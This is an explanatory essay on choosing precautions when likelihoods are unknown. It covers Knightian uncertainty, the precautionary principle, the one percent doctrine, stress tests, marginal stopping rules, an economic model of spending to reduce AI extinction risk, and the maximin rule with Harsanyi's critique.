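# Worst-case reasoning without likelihoods: how much protection is enough, and against what first

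## What worst-case reasoning without likelihoods is

Worst-case reasoning is a way of choosing precautions by considering the most harmful thing that could happen. People use it in nuclear safety, counterterrorism, bank supervision and environmental law, and more recently in arguments about artificial intelligence. They often also estimate how likely the worst outcome is. Some versions leave out that estimate, which makes it hard to decide how much to spend on protection and which threats to address first.

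Suppose a city planner has a list of ten possible disasters, including a dam failure, a chemical leak, an epidemic and a months-long power cut. The planner has $100 million and a fair idea of how many people each disaster would kill, but no probabilities. Every disaster seems to deserve some protection, but the planner cannot work out how much to spend before further protection stops being worth its cost, or which disaster to guard against first. The deadliest is not necessarily the one to start with, because it may not come for ten thousand years, while a smaller one may come next summer.

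Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, describes a society that faces 10, 20 or 1,000 potentially catastrophic hazards of unknown probability, plus an equal number of lesser hazards with probabilities between 1 and 90 percent. If it pays to eliminate even one of the catastrophic hazards, it may have no money left for the lesser hazards that are still extremely bad and 90 percent likely to happen.

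### Severity, likelihood and the kinds of not knowing

Severity is how bad an outcome would be if it happened. Likelihood is how probable the outcome is, either as a single figure or as a range. Multiply the two for each possible outcome, add up the products, and the result is the expected loss:

expected loss = (likelihood₁ × severity₁) + (likelihood₂ × severity₂) + …

Suppose the dam failure would kill 10,000 people and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in a given year. Its expected loss is one death a year. A heat wave that would kill 200 people and has a 1 in 4 chance of happening in a given year has an expected loss of 50 deaths a year. If the engineers were wrong and the dam's true chance of failure is 1 in 100, its expected loss is 100 deaths a year, which is more than the heat wave's, though its severity has not changed.

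Severity-only reasoning means choosing precautions by how bad the worst outcome is, without considering how likely it is. A planner who reasons this way knows how severe the worst outcome is but has no stopping rule, which is a rule for deciding when further spending, delay or restriction is no longer worthwhile.

The usual excuse for leaving likelihood out is that nobody knows it, and economists have argued about that excuse for a century. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. John Maynard Keynes made a related distinction the same year in *A Treatise on Probability*. According to a commentator whom Sunstein quotes, uncertainty for Keynes concerned the weight of the evidence behind a probability, and for Knight the probability itself. People may give a 50 percent chance of heads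 both to a coin that has landed heads in half of a thousand tosses and to a coin nobody has ever tossed, but they have far more evidence for the first figure. Keynes gave his best-known examples in a 1937 article (Sunstein dates the passage to 1921). He considered roulette not uncertain in his sense and the weather only moderately so, but he counted the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead as uncertain.

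Sunstein's own vocabulary has four grades:

| State of knowledge | What the decision-maker knows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | The outcomes and the probability of each | An activity with a 1 in 100,000 chance of death |
| Bounded uncertainty | The outcomes, and a range for the probability | A chance of catastrophe above 1 percent and below 10 percent |
| Knightian uncertainty | The outcomes, but no probabilities | Five bad outcomes are possible, and nobody can say more |
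| Ignorance | Neither the probabilities nor the nature of the harm | A hazard of a kind nobody has thought of |

The grades have no sharp boundaries. A probability range of 1.99 to 2 percent is risk for most purposes, and a range of 1 to 99 percent is close to pure Knightian uncertainty.

Some economists deny that Knightian uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman held that we may treat people as if they assign a probability to every conceivable event, since we can infer the numbers from their choices. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labrador retrievers make about cars and strangers, yet the dogs can still face real uncertainty. He sees no basis for choosing among 10, 20, 40 and 60 percent as the chance that artificial intelligence will produce horrific harm within 50 years. But he also thinks pure Knightian uncertainty is "pretty rare"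 in regulation, because officials can usually give at least a range. An argument may therefore omit likelihood because no one could estimate it or because no one tried, and the two cases deserve different treatment.

### The precautionary principle and Schneier's complaints

The precautionary principle is a family of principles that call for protection against serious harm before anyone has proved the harm. In its weak form, uncertainty does not excuse inaction against serious or irreversible risks, as in a version by Jessica Stern and Jonathan Wiener that the sociologist Frank Furedi cites in *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment* (2009). The weak form is hard to dispute, since people install smoke alarms without proof that a fire is coming. But it does not specify how much protection to provide.

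The strong form goes further and holds an activity back until someone shows that it is safe. Nassim Taleb and colleagues came close to this in a 2014 paper on genetically modified crops, where they argued that current models predicting no harm is not enough reason to expose an entire system to something poorly understood. Whether the restriction can ever end depends on what counts as showing safety, and it can't end if that means proving that disaster is impossible.

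That demand for proof is one of four faults that the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2010), in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, found with imagining the worst outcome and then acting as if it were certain. Worst-case thinkers, he wrote, assume that whoever proposes an action must prove the nightmare impossible. He objects to a standard of proof that no one can meet, but he says in the same essay that people who propose a change should have to justify it over the status quo.

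He also complains that worst-case thinking counts the harm an action might do but leaves out its benefits. Dylan Evans's *Nightmare Scenario* (2012) illustrates this with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission concluded that the released radiation would cause either no cancers or too few to detect. The public was unconvinced, and by Evans's account the United States built no new nuclear plants for 30 years. Evans argues that the coal and oil plants built instead surely did far more harm than the accident had.

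Schneier's next objection is the most serious one for severity-only reasoning. He argues that worst-case thinking can support any position or its opposite, and calls it "a cheap trick to justify what you already believe." A nuclear plant might melt down, but without it a country might run short of power and slide into anarchy. Planes that fly near volcanic ash may crash, but if they stay on the ground, organs will not reach transplant patients in time. Saddam Hussein might have had weapons and used them, but invading Iraq might have destabilized the Middle East. In each case, someone can vividly describe deaths that could follow from either choice. A person who can consider only those descriptions has no way to choose between them, and will probably go with whichever fear they already had.

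The last complaint is that worst-case thinking leads people to focus on what they can imagine instead of what they know, so the less they know, the more they can find to be alarmed about. His example is Donald Rumsfeld, the US defense secretary, who told reporters in 2002 that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. That is often reasonable as logic, but when it is used as a ground for action, a failed search for weapons leaves the case for war as strong as before.

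Schneier overreaches when he calls the feared events "extreme but improbable". Calling them improbable is a claim about their likelihood, which he can't justify under real Knightian uncertainty. His complaints about the ledger and about opposite conclusions do not depend on that claim.

### Possibilistic thinking and the one percent doctrine

Schneier's essay contrasts probabilistic with "possibilistic" thinking and quotes Furedi, who had described the shift from the first to the second at length a year earlier. People who think probabilistically ask what is likely to go wrong, while those who think possibilistically ask what can possibly go wrong, to which Furedi remarks that the answer is always "everything". Furedi finds the same habit among environmental campaigners, among officials who prepared for the millennium bug (the fear that computers would read the year 2000 as 1900), and in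 the war on terror. He quotes the US National Security Strategy of 2002, which held that "the greater the threat, the greater is the risk of inaction". This ties the danger of waiting to the size of the threat, and if "threat" means only the harm an enemy could do, the argument leaves out likelihood.

Furedi attributes the change to a culture that has lost confidence in knowledge. This claim about a cultural mood is hard to test, and it does not settle whether anyone could have estimated useful probabilities for the threats in question.

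The best-known statement of this attitude comes from the same period and is attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney. In a PBS NewsHour interview titled *The One Percent Doctrine*, the journalist Ron Suskind read a scene from his book of the same name, set in the White House in November 2001. Intelligence officers had just told Cheney that Osama bin Laden had met Pakistani nuclear scientists in Kandahar. According to Suskind, Cheney replied that even a 1 percent chance of such scientists helping al-Qaeda develop a bomb had to be treated "as a certainty, in terms of our response."

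Strictly speaking, the doctrine does use a likelihood, because it treats any threat with at least a 1 percent chance as certain. This multiplies the expected loss from a 1 percent threat by a hundred. If the city planner faces ten such threats, the expected number of disasters is one-tenth, but a planner who followed the doctrine would prepare for ten. A 60 percent threat would also get the same response as a 1 percent threat, so likelihood could not help rank threats above the threshold.

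No government could treat every one-percent threat as a certainty. *The One Percent Doctrine*, a 2006 review in Washington Monthly, pointed out that the Bush administration had obviously not done so. Something other than the doctrine therefore determined which threats got the full response.

### Clarke's defense of imagining the worst

Before these critics wrote, the Rutgers sociologist Lee Clarke had used the term "possibilistic thinking" with approval. In *Worst Cases* (2005), he argued that people should do more worst-case thinking and emphasize consequences over probabilities. This means asking, for example, what would happen if terrorists commandeered four planes at once or if the power grid went down for six months.

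His main reason is that probabilities can make people complacent. Almost any particular large disaster is unlikely, so a planner who sorts events by probability sees a safe future. Averages don't help much either, because in Clarke's view there are no "average events" among real disasters. *Probability/Possibility* (2005), a blog post that quotes him, adds that events too rare to expect individually may together make it likely that one of them will happen. With 100 independent disasters at 1 percent a year each, the chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Someone who rounds every small probability down to zero will miss this. The calculation depends on those probabilities, so it justifies considering rare events but not ignoring how rare they are.

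Clarke's everyday examples of worst-case thinking also involve likelihoods. In *An Interview with Lee Clarke*, which his publisher released with the book, he observes that air passengers know a crash is very unlikely and also know what happens if a plane gets into serious trouble at thirty thousand feet. He thinks it reasonable to worry about both. He then compares worst-case thinking to buying life insurance, which people do even though they probably will not die today. But insurers set premiums from death rates, and a buyer with no idea of the likelihood of dying could not tell whether a premium was fair.

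Hurricane Katrina is a better example for Clarke's argument. He described the flooding of New Orleans in his book before the storm struck in 2005. By his account, engineers already had the means to keep the water out, and social scientists could say how many residents would not leave and what help they would need. A city could learn from this, without knowing the odds of a hurricane in any given year, that its evacuation plan would leave people stranded.

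He also wants imagination to be disciplined, and his example is the 1977 collision of two Boeing 747s on Tenerife, which killed 583 people. In *Worst Case Disasters of the Past* he notes that perhaps a dozen things had to go wrong, and that the disaster would not have happened if any one of them had not. Tracing such a chain shows where it could have been stopped, and also exposes scenarios that need too many coincidences. His later article, *Possibilistic thinking*, presents the approach as one that complements probability and does not ignore likelihood.

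Clarke does not reason from severity alone, so the criticism in Schneier's essay largely does not apply to him. But he does not tell planners how much preparation is enough. "Worst cases can always be worse," he says in the interview, which is true but does not help them decide where to stop. The London Review of Books asked him in *Short Cuts* how many other priorities people should shelve to prepare for the worst.

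### What a stress scenario can do

Engineers and bank supervisors routinely ask Clarke's "what if" by using stress scenarios. A stress scenario is a description of a bad event, with no probability attached. Testing a system against one is a good way to learn whether the system would survive that event and, if not, where it would break.

Every year the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, tests how large banks would fare in a hypothetical recession. For 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) chose a scenario in which unemployment peaks at 10 percent, house prices fall by about 30 percent and commercial property prices fall by 39 percent. It stated that its scenarios are not forecasts. The *2026 June Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test* (2026) reported that the 32 banks tested could absorb nearly $708 billion in losses and go on lending. Their combined core capital ratio, which compares mainly shareholders'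 money with the banks' assets weighted by risk, fell in the test from 12.8 percent to a low of 11.2 percent, still 6.7 percentage points above the required minimum of 4.5 percent. A supervisor can calculate this margin without judging how likely such a recession is, but cannot tell from the calculation whether the margin is too small or wastefully large.

Nuclear regulators use scenarios mainly to look for breaking points. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, the European regulators' group ENSREG developed stress tests, which its page *Nuclear safety stress tests* describes as targeted reassessments of safety margins. In Belgium, FANC's *Belgian Stress Tests Specifications* (2011) required plant operators to assume that their defenses failed one after another, "irrespective of the probability of this loss". First the plant loses the outside grid, then its ordinary backup generators, then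 any other backup source. At each step, the operator had to state how long the plant could hold out before severe fuel damage became unavoidable. Operators also had to assume that light portable equipment could reach the site only after 24 hours, and heavy equipment only after 72. A plant that could hold out for just eight hours would therefore have a gap of at least sixteen hours to close, however rare such a blackout may be.

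The operators also had to look for "cliff-edge effects", points at which a little more stress causes much more damage. Water just below the top of a dike does little harm, but a slightly higher flood swamps the plant. Similarly, batteries carry the load until they are empty. An average over many mild years would hide such a point, but operators can find it by testing a scenario severe enough to pass it. The city planner could test all ten disasters this way and might discover that one hospital's generators are in a basement that floods. That finding wouldn't settle whether to move the generators before strengthening the dam. The Belgian specification also included a request for the main results of operators' probabilistic safety assessments, and it left the choice of remedies to the national authorities.

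## How a likelihood tells a decision-maker when to stop spending

A stress test can show a city planner that the hospital's generators would flood under the tested conditions, but not how much to spend on protecting them. For that, the planner also needs to know how likely the flood is and how much each extra dollar of protection lowers that likelihood. With these two figures and the size of the loss, the planner can work out when to stop spending.

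### The rule and a worked example

Call the amount spent x. Let L be the loss in dollars if the disaster happens, and let p(x) be the residual risk, the probability that it still happens after the planner has spent x. The planner pays x for certain and also faces an expected loss of p(x) times L, so the total to keep as low as possible is

total cost = x + p(x)L

Now suppose the planner considers spending one more dollar. It adds a dollar to the first term and takes −p′(x)L off the second. Here p′(x) is the rate at which the probability changes as spending rises. It is negative, because protection lowers the probability, and the minus sign turns it into a saving. The extra dollar is worthwhile as long as it removes more than a dollar of expected loss. The planner should therefore stop where

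−p′(x)L = 1

If even the first dollar removes less than a dollar of expected loss, the best amount to spend is zero.

The rule assumes that protection has diminishing returns. If half a sea wall does nothing, the first dollar looks useless, and the planner has to compare the total cost of a finished wall with the total cost of no wall. The rule also gives a dollar of expected loss the same weight as a dollar spent. A planner who dislikes gambling with large losses can raise L to account for that.

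Take a disaster that would cost $1,000 billion, and suppose that protection works according to

p(x) = p₀ × e^(−0.1x)

where x is in billions of dollars and p₀ is the likelihood if the planner spends nothing. Under this formula every $6.9 billion halves the remaining risk. Putting it into the stopping rule gives a best spend of 10 × ln(100p₀), or zero where that figure is negative.

| Likelihood with no spending | Saving in expected loss from the first dollar | Best spend | Best spend plus remaining expected loss |
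|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 | $0 | $10bn |
| 5% | $5 | $16bn | $26bn |
| 10% | $10 | $23bn | $33bn |
| 100% (the planner treats the disaster as certain) | $100 | $46bn | $56bn |

The severity is $1,000 billion in every row, but the best amount to spend ranges from nothing to $46 billion. The residual risk at the stopping point is always 1 percent, because at that level another dollar removes exactly one dollar of expected loss. A planner who starts at 10 percent has to spend a lot to reach that point, while one who starts at 1 percent has no reason to spend anything. The 1 percent is also the break-even probability for the first dollar of protection, which can help even a planner who knows little about the actual likelihood.

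The break-even probability depends on how well protection works. If each dollar were half as effective, the break-even probability would rise from 1 to 2 percent. The best amount to spend against a 10 percent hazard would also rise, from $23 billion to about $32 billion, because protection would take more money but still be worth buying. But if each dollar were a tenth as effective, the first dollar spent against that hazard would only break even, and the planner should spend nothing.

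### What severity-only reasoning does with the same disaster

A planner who leaves out likelihood might decide to act as if the disaster will happen. This gives a stopping point of $46 billion, based on the size of the loss and how well protection works. But the planner would spend the same $46 billion on every hazard with the same loss and the same response to spending, however likely it is. If the true likelihood is 10 percent, the mistake is fairly mild, and the total cost is about $47 billion instead of $33 billion. If it is 1 percent, the planner follows the one percent doctrine exactly and spends $46 billion to lower the expected loss from $10 billion to $0.1 billion.

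Alternatively, the planner might keep spending until the disaster is impossible. In this example that never happens, because p(x) keeps halving without reaching zero. Starting from 5 percent, the risk falls to one in a million after about $108 billion and to one in a billion after about $177 billion. The last $69 billion removes less than $1 million of expected loss, but some risk remains, so the planner would have to keep spending until the money ran out.

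Some precautions remove a risk completely. A city can make a dam failure impossible by taking down the dam, and a planner who insists on eliminating the risk would stop spending once the dam was gone. Whether taking it down is sensible depends on how much water and electricity the dam supplies and how likely it is to fail.

### Jones's model of spending on AI's existential risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) applies the same kind of rule to the possibility that artificial intelligence kills everyone. This could happen, he suggests, if people used AI to make something like an extremely lethal virus, or if a superintelligent system itself wiped out humanity. He assumes that companies will develop AI and asks how much to spend on making it less dangerous.

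He starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP, through reduced economic activity, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. He doesn't claim that 4 percent was the right amount. But US agencies usually value a life at around $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000).

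In the model, a typical person has income y and divides it between consumption c and spending x on reducing the risk. A one-time risk of extinction, δ(x), comes due at the end of the period. People who survive it go on to a future worth V. The person's problem is to

maximize u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV, subject to c + x = y

where u(c) is the satisfaction from consuming c and β discounts the future slightly. The best choice satisfies what economists call the first-order condition:

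u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV

The left side is the satisfaction a person loses by consuming one dollar less, and the right side is the expected gain from spending that dollar on reducing risk. Dividing both sides by u′(c) gives the planner's stopping rule again, with L replaced by βV/u′(c), the value of the rest of the person's life measured in today's consumption.

Jones then rearranges the condition to show what the answer depends on. If s is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk,

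s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is an elasticity, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. For a first rough estimate, Jones uses an elasticity of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent, and values a life at 180 years' consumption ($10 million divided by average US consumption of $56,000). The product of the three is 1.8 percent. An elasticity of 0.1 and a risk of 0.1 percent would give the same result, since only the product matters.

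In the full model the risk falls with spending along a curve like the one in the planner's example, except that part of it stays however much people spend:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that spending can remove, and α reflects how effective the spending is. Jones sets α by asking what fraction ξ of the removable risk would disappear if society spent a year's GDP on reducing it.

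| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk with no spending (δ₀) | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Share of the risk that spending can remove (φ) | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove (ξ) | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
| Years until the risk comes due (T) | 10 | 5 to 20 |

The baseline places no value on future generations and discounts the future by 1 percent a year. It also assumes that extra consumption matters less to people the more they already consume. The risk is ten years away, and by then a person who is now 40 and expects to live to 80 will have 30 years left instead of 40. Jones therefore scales the value of life down to $7.5 million, or 135 years of consumption. Discounting reduces this to about 122 years of consumption.

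These are the results as he changes the extinction risk and holds everything else at the baseline:

| Extinction risk with no spending | Best share of GDP to spend each year | Extinction risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |

In all four rows, the outcome to avoid is the death of everyone. If a society treated extinction as certain and put 100 percent into the same equation, the answer would be about 60 percent of GDP a year.

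Severity matters in the model as much as likelihood does. When Jones halves the value of a life to $5 million, the best share falls from 15.8 to 8.3 percent, the same fall as when he halves the risk. It rises to 29.5 percent if people also care about one future generation as large as the present population. The best share can fall below the baseline whether spending is less or more effective. It is 7.2 percent if a year's GDP would remove only 20 percent of the removable risk, because the money does little, and 12.5 percent if it would remove 80 percent, because less money is enough.

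### The risk below which the model spends nothing

Jones's model recommends no spending when the first dollar costs more than it is worth, which happens when

α × φ × δ₀ × (discounted value of life) < 1

In the baseline, α is −10 × ln(1 − 0.5), or 6.93. Multiplying this by 0.5, the discount factor of 0.904 and 135 gives about 423, so the condition becomes 423 × δ₀ < 1. Optimal spending in the model is therefore zero if the extinction risk is below 1/423, or about 0.24 percent. Jones also gives a simpler approximation that replaces 6.93 with ξ × T, which is 5, and rounds the discounted value of life to 120. The threshold is then 1/300, or about 0.33 percent.

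Someone who reasons from severity alone could not accept either threshold, because extinction is equally severe whether its likelihood is 0.2 percent or 2 percent. In Jones's model, however, spending rises from nothing at 0.2 percent to almost a quarter of GDP at 2 percent.

Because all the inputs are uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from the ranges in the table of inputs. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65.1 percent of the runs and zero in 33.1 percent. The zeros came from runs in which the risk was low or spending did little to reduce it. When he let the risk go as high as 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP and the proportion of runs with zero spending fell to 12.8 percent.

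The 8.1 percent is an average of the best spending amounts for people who know which simulation run they are in. A government does not know that and has to choose one amount for all the possibilities, and the best such amount may differ from the average. The simulations are better evidence of how widely the best amount varies between runs than of what a government should spend.

### A problem with the units

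Jones's percentages also look too high for his own assumptions. He values removing a 1 percent risk entirely at about 1.2 years of income, and removing the half that spending can affect at 0.6 years. Yet his baseline recommends spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, or almost 1.6 years of income, to lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. By his own valuation, that reduction is worth only about 0.4 years of income, a quarter of what it costs, so a decision-maker following the stopping rule would spend less.

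The model seems to measure spending in decades of income but the value of life in years of income. In the risk formula, an x of 1 stands for ten years of GDP. The value of life, 135, is in years of consumption, and would be 13.5 in decades. A simpler check uses Jones's slides from August 2025, in which spending a full year's GDP reduces the baseline risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, which is less than a third of a year's GDP per person. His introductory estimate does not have this problem, because he spreads the $100,000 over twenty years and gets about 5 percent of income a year, before allowing for how well the spending works.

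With consistent units, each best share of GDP in the results table corresponds to a risk ten times as high. In the baseline model, the best share would then be zero below a risk of about 2.4 percent, 8.3 percent of GDP a year at a risk of 5 percent, and 15.8 percent at a risk of 10 percent. It would also be zero in most runs of the main simulations, where the risk never exceeds 2 percent.

The correction changes what the model implies about AI, but not the logic of the stopping rule. With consistent units, Jones's 1 percent baseline risk, which he calls relatively conservative, is too low to justify any spending at the baseline effectiveness. Higher estimates still justify a lot of spending. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At those levels, the corrected model recommends spending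 the 8.3 and 15.8 percent given above.

The baseline figures have not changed since Jones's January 2025 draft. The paper was later published as a chapter of *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2025), and Jones still concludes in the abstract that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year "can be justified" in most of the cases he considered.

### Which guess decides the answer

The most common objection to the model is that its inputs are guesses. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, the economist Danial Lashkari pointed to "huge uncertainty" about the parameters and to several reasons to distrust the survey of AI researchers, including overconfidence and the framing of the questions. He quoted Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main US association of AI researchers, who complained that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk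 perspective". The risk figure also assumes that a misaligned superintelligence, one with goals its makers did not intend, will harm humans. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) notes that work like Jones's takes this for granted.

There is even less evidence on how effective safety spending is. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (a factor of more than a thousand) thought a summary of Jones's paper had left out "how much AI risk reduction you get per dollar". The paper includes this as ξ, but Jones set its baseline at 50 percent without data on what safety spending has achieved. Li Gan (2026) writes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research removes.

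It is also unclear what the money would buy. The economist Joshua Gans, in *I think we will be ok*, argues that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI's improvement dramatically. In that case the main loss would be the benefits of AI that people go without, which Jones's x does not measure. Lashkari similarly doubted that anyone can separate spending on safety from decisions about how fast to develop AI, since most proposed safety measures affect both. According to a summary of Growiec and Prettner's paper *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), in some of their cases a rational person would prefer not to develop transformative AI at all, an option that Jones's model excludes from the start.

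The value of a life is also uncertain. Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, doubted that the standard $10 million applies to extinction, though she thought it "seems incontrovertible" that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk. By her rough estimate, the United States spent $3 billion on asteroid protection, which lowered the ten-year probability of an impact that would wipe out its population by 1.2 in 100,000. With 340 million people at risk, this implies a value of about $0.75 million a life, a tenth of the $7.5 million in Jones's model. If that were the right figure, his threshold for spending anything would rise tenfold, from 0.24 to 2.4 percent as published, or from 2.4 to 24 percent with consistent units.

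But low spending on asteroid defense may not reveal how bad people think extinction would be. Chevalier suggests that the public may have trouble judging very small probabilities, and that countries may leave asteroid defense to others because it protects everyone regardless of who pays. Her calculation still shows that severity is also an uncertain input, even when everyone agrees that the whole population would die.

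Counting future generations can make the severity of a catastrophe much larger. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley say that one prominent argument from the interests of future people implies reducing the risk of existential catastrophe "even at extreme cost to the present generation". They think democratic governments cannot base policy on such an argument, but that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes than governments do now.

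The best reply to the complaint that the inputs are guesses is that the model shows which guess a disagreement is about. Suppose two people agree that AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. One thinks spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, while the other thinks it would remove a tenth. With the other inputs at the baseline and the units consistent, the first should want to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year and the second nothing. Evidence on whether safety research works would help them resolve this, but arguing about how bad extinction would be would not, because they already agree about that. Lashkari, despite his doubts about the inputs, praised the paper as "admirably bold" and urged economists not to abandon important problems for lack of data.

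"I can't tell you exactly what the right number is," Jones told the Stanford business school in an article by Gilson (2026), but he thought it was far above current spending and put it at 1 percent of US GDP or more, over $310 billion a year. In the same article he argued for action partly from the value of human life and from the fact that the risk is "there and not zero". That argument is close to severity-only reasoning, and his own model does not support it. In the model, optimal spending is zero when the risk is 0.1 percent, even though the risk still exists.

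Gan has also approached the problem by fixing the budget first. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a regulator can take computing power from an AI company's customers and give it to safety research, as long as customers lose no more than 11.5 percent of the services they would otherwise receive while AI advances to the level of top human experts. If the likelihood of catastrophe without the measure is 75 percent, the best timing of that research lowers it to 51 percent. If the likelihood is 25 percent, the same budget lowers it to 14 percent. Customers give up the same amount in both cases, but the likelihood falls by 24 percentage points in the first and 11 in the second. The regulator can use the model to decide how to spend a given budget, but choosing the size of the budget also requires deciding how much each percentage point is worth.

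## What the maximin rule does with a catastrophe

The stopping rule needs a likelihood, which a planner may not have. Decision theorists have an older rule for that situation, called maximin, which uses only the outcomes. The decision-maker finds the worst possible outcome of each option and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is the most exact form of severity-only reasoning, so anyone can work out what it recommends.

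The mathematician Abraham Wald brought the rule into statistics in work he published between 1939 and 1950. Sniedovich, in *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, describes it as a game in which the decision-maker moves first and nature then replies with whatever does the most harm. One of his examples has three options and five scenarios, with payoffs in dollars:

| Option | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 | Scenario 5 | Worst payoff |
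|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| B | 8 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 8 | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

Maximin selects A because no other option guarantees as much as $4. C pays more than A in three of the five scenarios, but maximin ranks it lower because its worst payoff is a dollar less. In another of Sniedovich's tables, maximin selects an option that pays $3 in all ten scenarios over all the others, each of which averages about $450 but pays $2 or less in its single worst scenario.

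### Partial and complete protection

Return to the disaster that would cost $1,000 billion. Suppose the planner can buy a safeguard for $20 billion that would stop most threats but not all of them. For $900 billion the planner can remove the danger altogether, for example by taking down the dam and replacing what it supplied. These are the results in billions of dollars:

| Option | No threat arises | A threat the safeguard would stop | A threat that would get past the safeguard | Worst case |
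|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | −1,000 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Buy the safeguard | −20 | −20 | −1,020 | −1,020 |
| Remove the danger | −900 | −900 | −900 | −900 |

A planner who follows maximin removes the danger, but does nothing if removal is unavailable or costs $1,001 billion. The planner never chooses the safeguard, because it leaves the disaster possible and adds its own cost to the total.

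The same thing follows from the cost formula behind the stopping rule. There the planner minimized x + p(x)L, where x is spending, p(x) the residual risk and L the loss. Under maximin the quantity to minimize is

worst-case cost = x + L, if p(x) is above zero

worst-case cost = x, if p(x) is zero

As long as any risk remains, each extra dollar of spending makes the worst case a dollar worse. Spending improves the worst case only if it brings the risk to zero, which is worth any price below L. Under maximin, the best choice is therefore either to spend nothing or to pay for complete removal, and the size of p(x) does not affect which.

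Suppose the disaster is 10 percent likely and the safeguard would stop 99 of every 100 threats. The expected cost is $100 billion for doing nothing, $21 billion for the safeguard and $900 billion for removal. Maximin requires removal, at more than forty times the expected cost of the safeguard. If the likelihood is one in a million, the expected cost of doing nothing is $1 million, but maximin still requires spending $900 billion on removal.

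In the earlier example, every $6.9 billion spent on protection halved the risk but never eliminated it. A maximin planner would therefore spend nothing, even if the disaster were certain to happen without protection. The planner who acted as if the disaster would happen spent $46 billion, although both planners faced the same loss and considered only its severity, not its likelihood.

Maximin is less extreme about measures that make a disaster less severe. If an evacuation plan would cut the loss from $1,000 billion to $600 billion, a maximin planner would pay up to $400 billion for it. Sniedovich gives an example with a public facility that needs protection from natural disasters, at one of five levels. In the worst of his five scenarios, the figures in millions of dollars are:

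| Protection | Cost | Damage in the worst scenario | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Low | 1 | 14 | 15 |
| Medium | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| High | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| Very high | 12 | 0 | 12 |

Each step up in protection saves slightly more in the worst scenario than it costs, so maximin selects the most expensive level, very high protection. High protection costs half as much and already prevents all damage in the other four scenarios. Very high protection has a lower expected cost than high protection only if the probability of the worst scenario is above 6/7, or about 86 percent. For measures of this kind, maximin does give a stopping point, but it is the level that would suit a planner who knew the worst scenario would happen.

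### Harsanyi's flight to Chicago

The best-known attack on maximin came out of an argument about justice. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls asked what principles people would agree on if they did not know their own wealth, talents or place in society. He thought they would use maximin, judging each possible society by how its worst-off member fares. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), the economist John Harsanyi liked the thought experiment, which he had used himself in the 1950s, but thought maximin ruined it.

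Harsanyi imagines someone in New York choosing between a tedious, badly paid job there and an excellent job in Chicago that starts the next day, so taking it means flying. The worst possible outcome of choosing Chicago is death in a plane crash, which is worse than being stuck with a dull job in New York. Maximin therefore requires the New York job, however safe the flight and however much better the work in Chicago. By the same reasoning, Harsanyi adds, nobody could ever cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married.

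He objects that maximin makes behavior depend entirely on unlikely misfortunes, no matter how small a probability the person gives them. Suppose someone values life with the Chicago job at 100, life with the New York job at 99 and death at 0. The better job adds very little, but the flight is still worth taking if the chance of a crash is below 1 percent. Under maximin, flying is right if a crash is impossible and wrong if the chance is one in a trillion. The same jump makes a planner pay $900 billion to remove the last small part of a risk and nothing to remove the rest.

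According to Harsanyi, maximin and related rules prevailed from the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s, until decision theorists noticed how often they led to unacceptable decisions. Most then switched to maximizing expected utility, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability. Harsanyi agrees with Rawls that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable decisions, but says this happens only when the option it picks has the highest, or nearly the highest, expected utility available.

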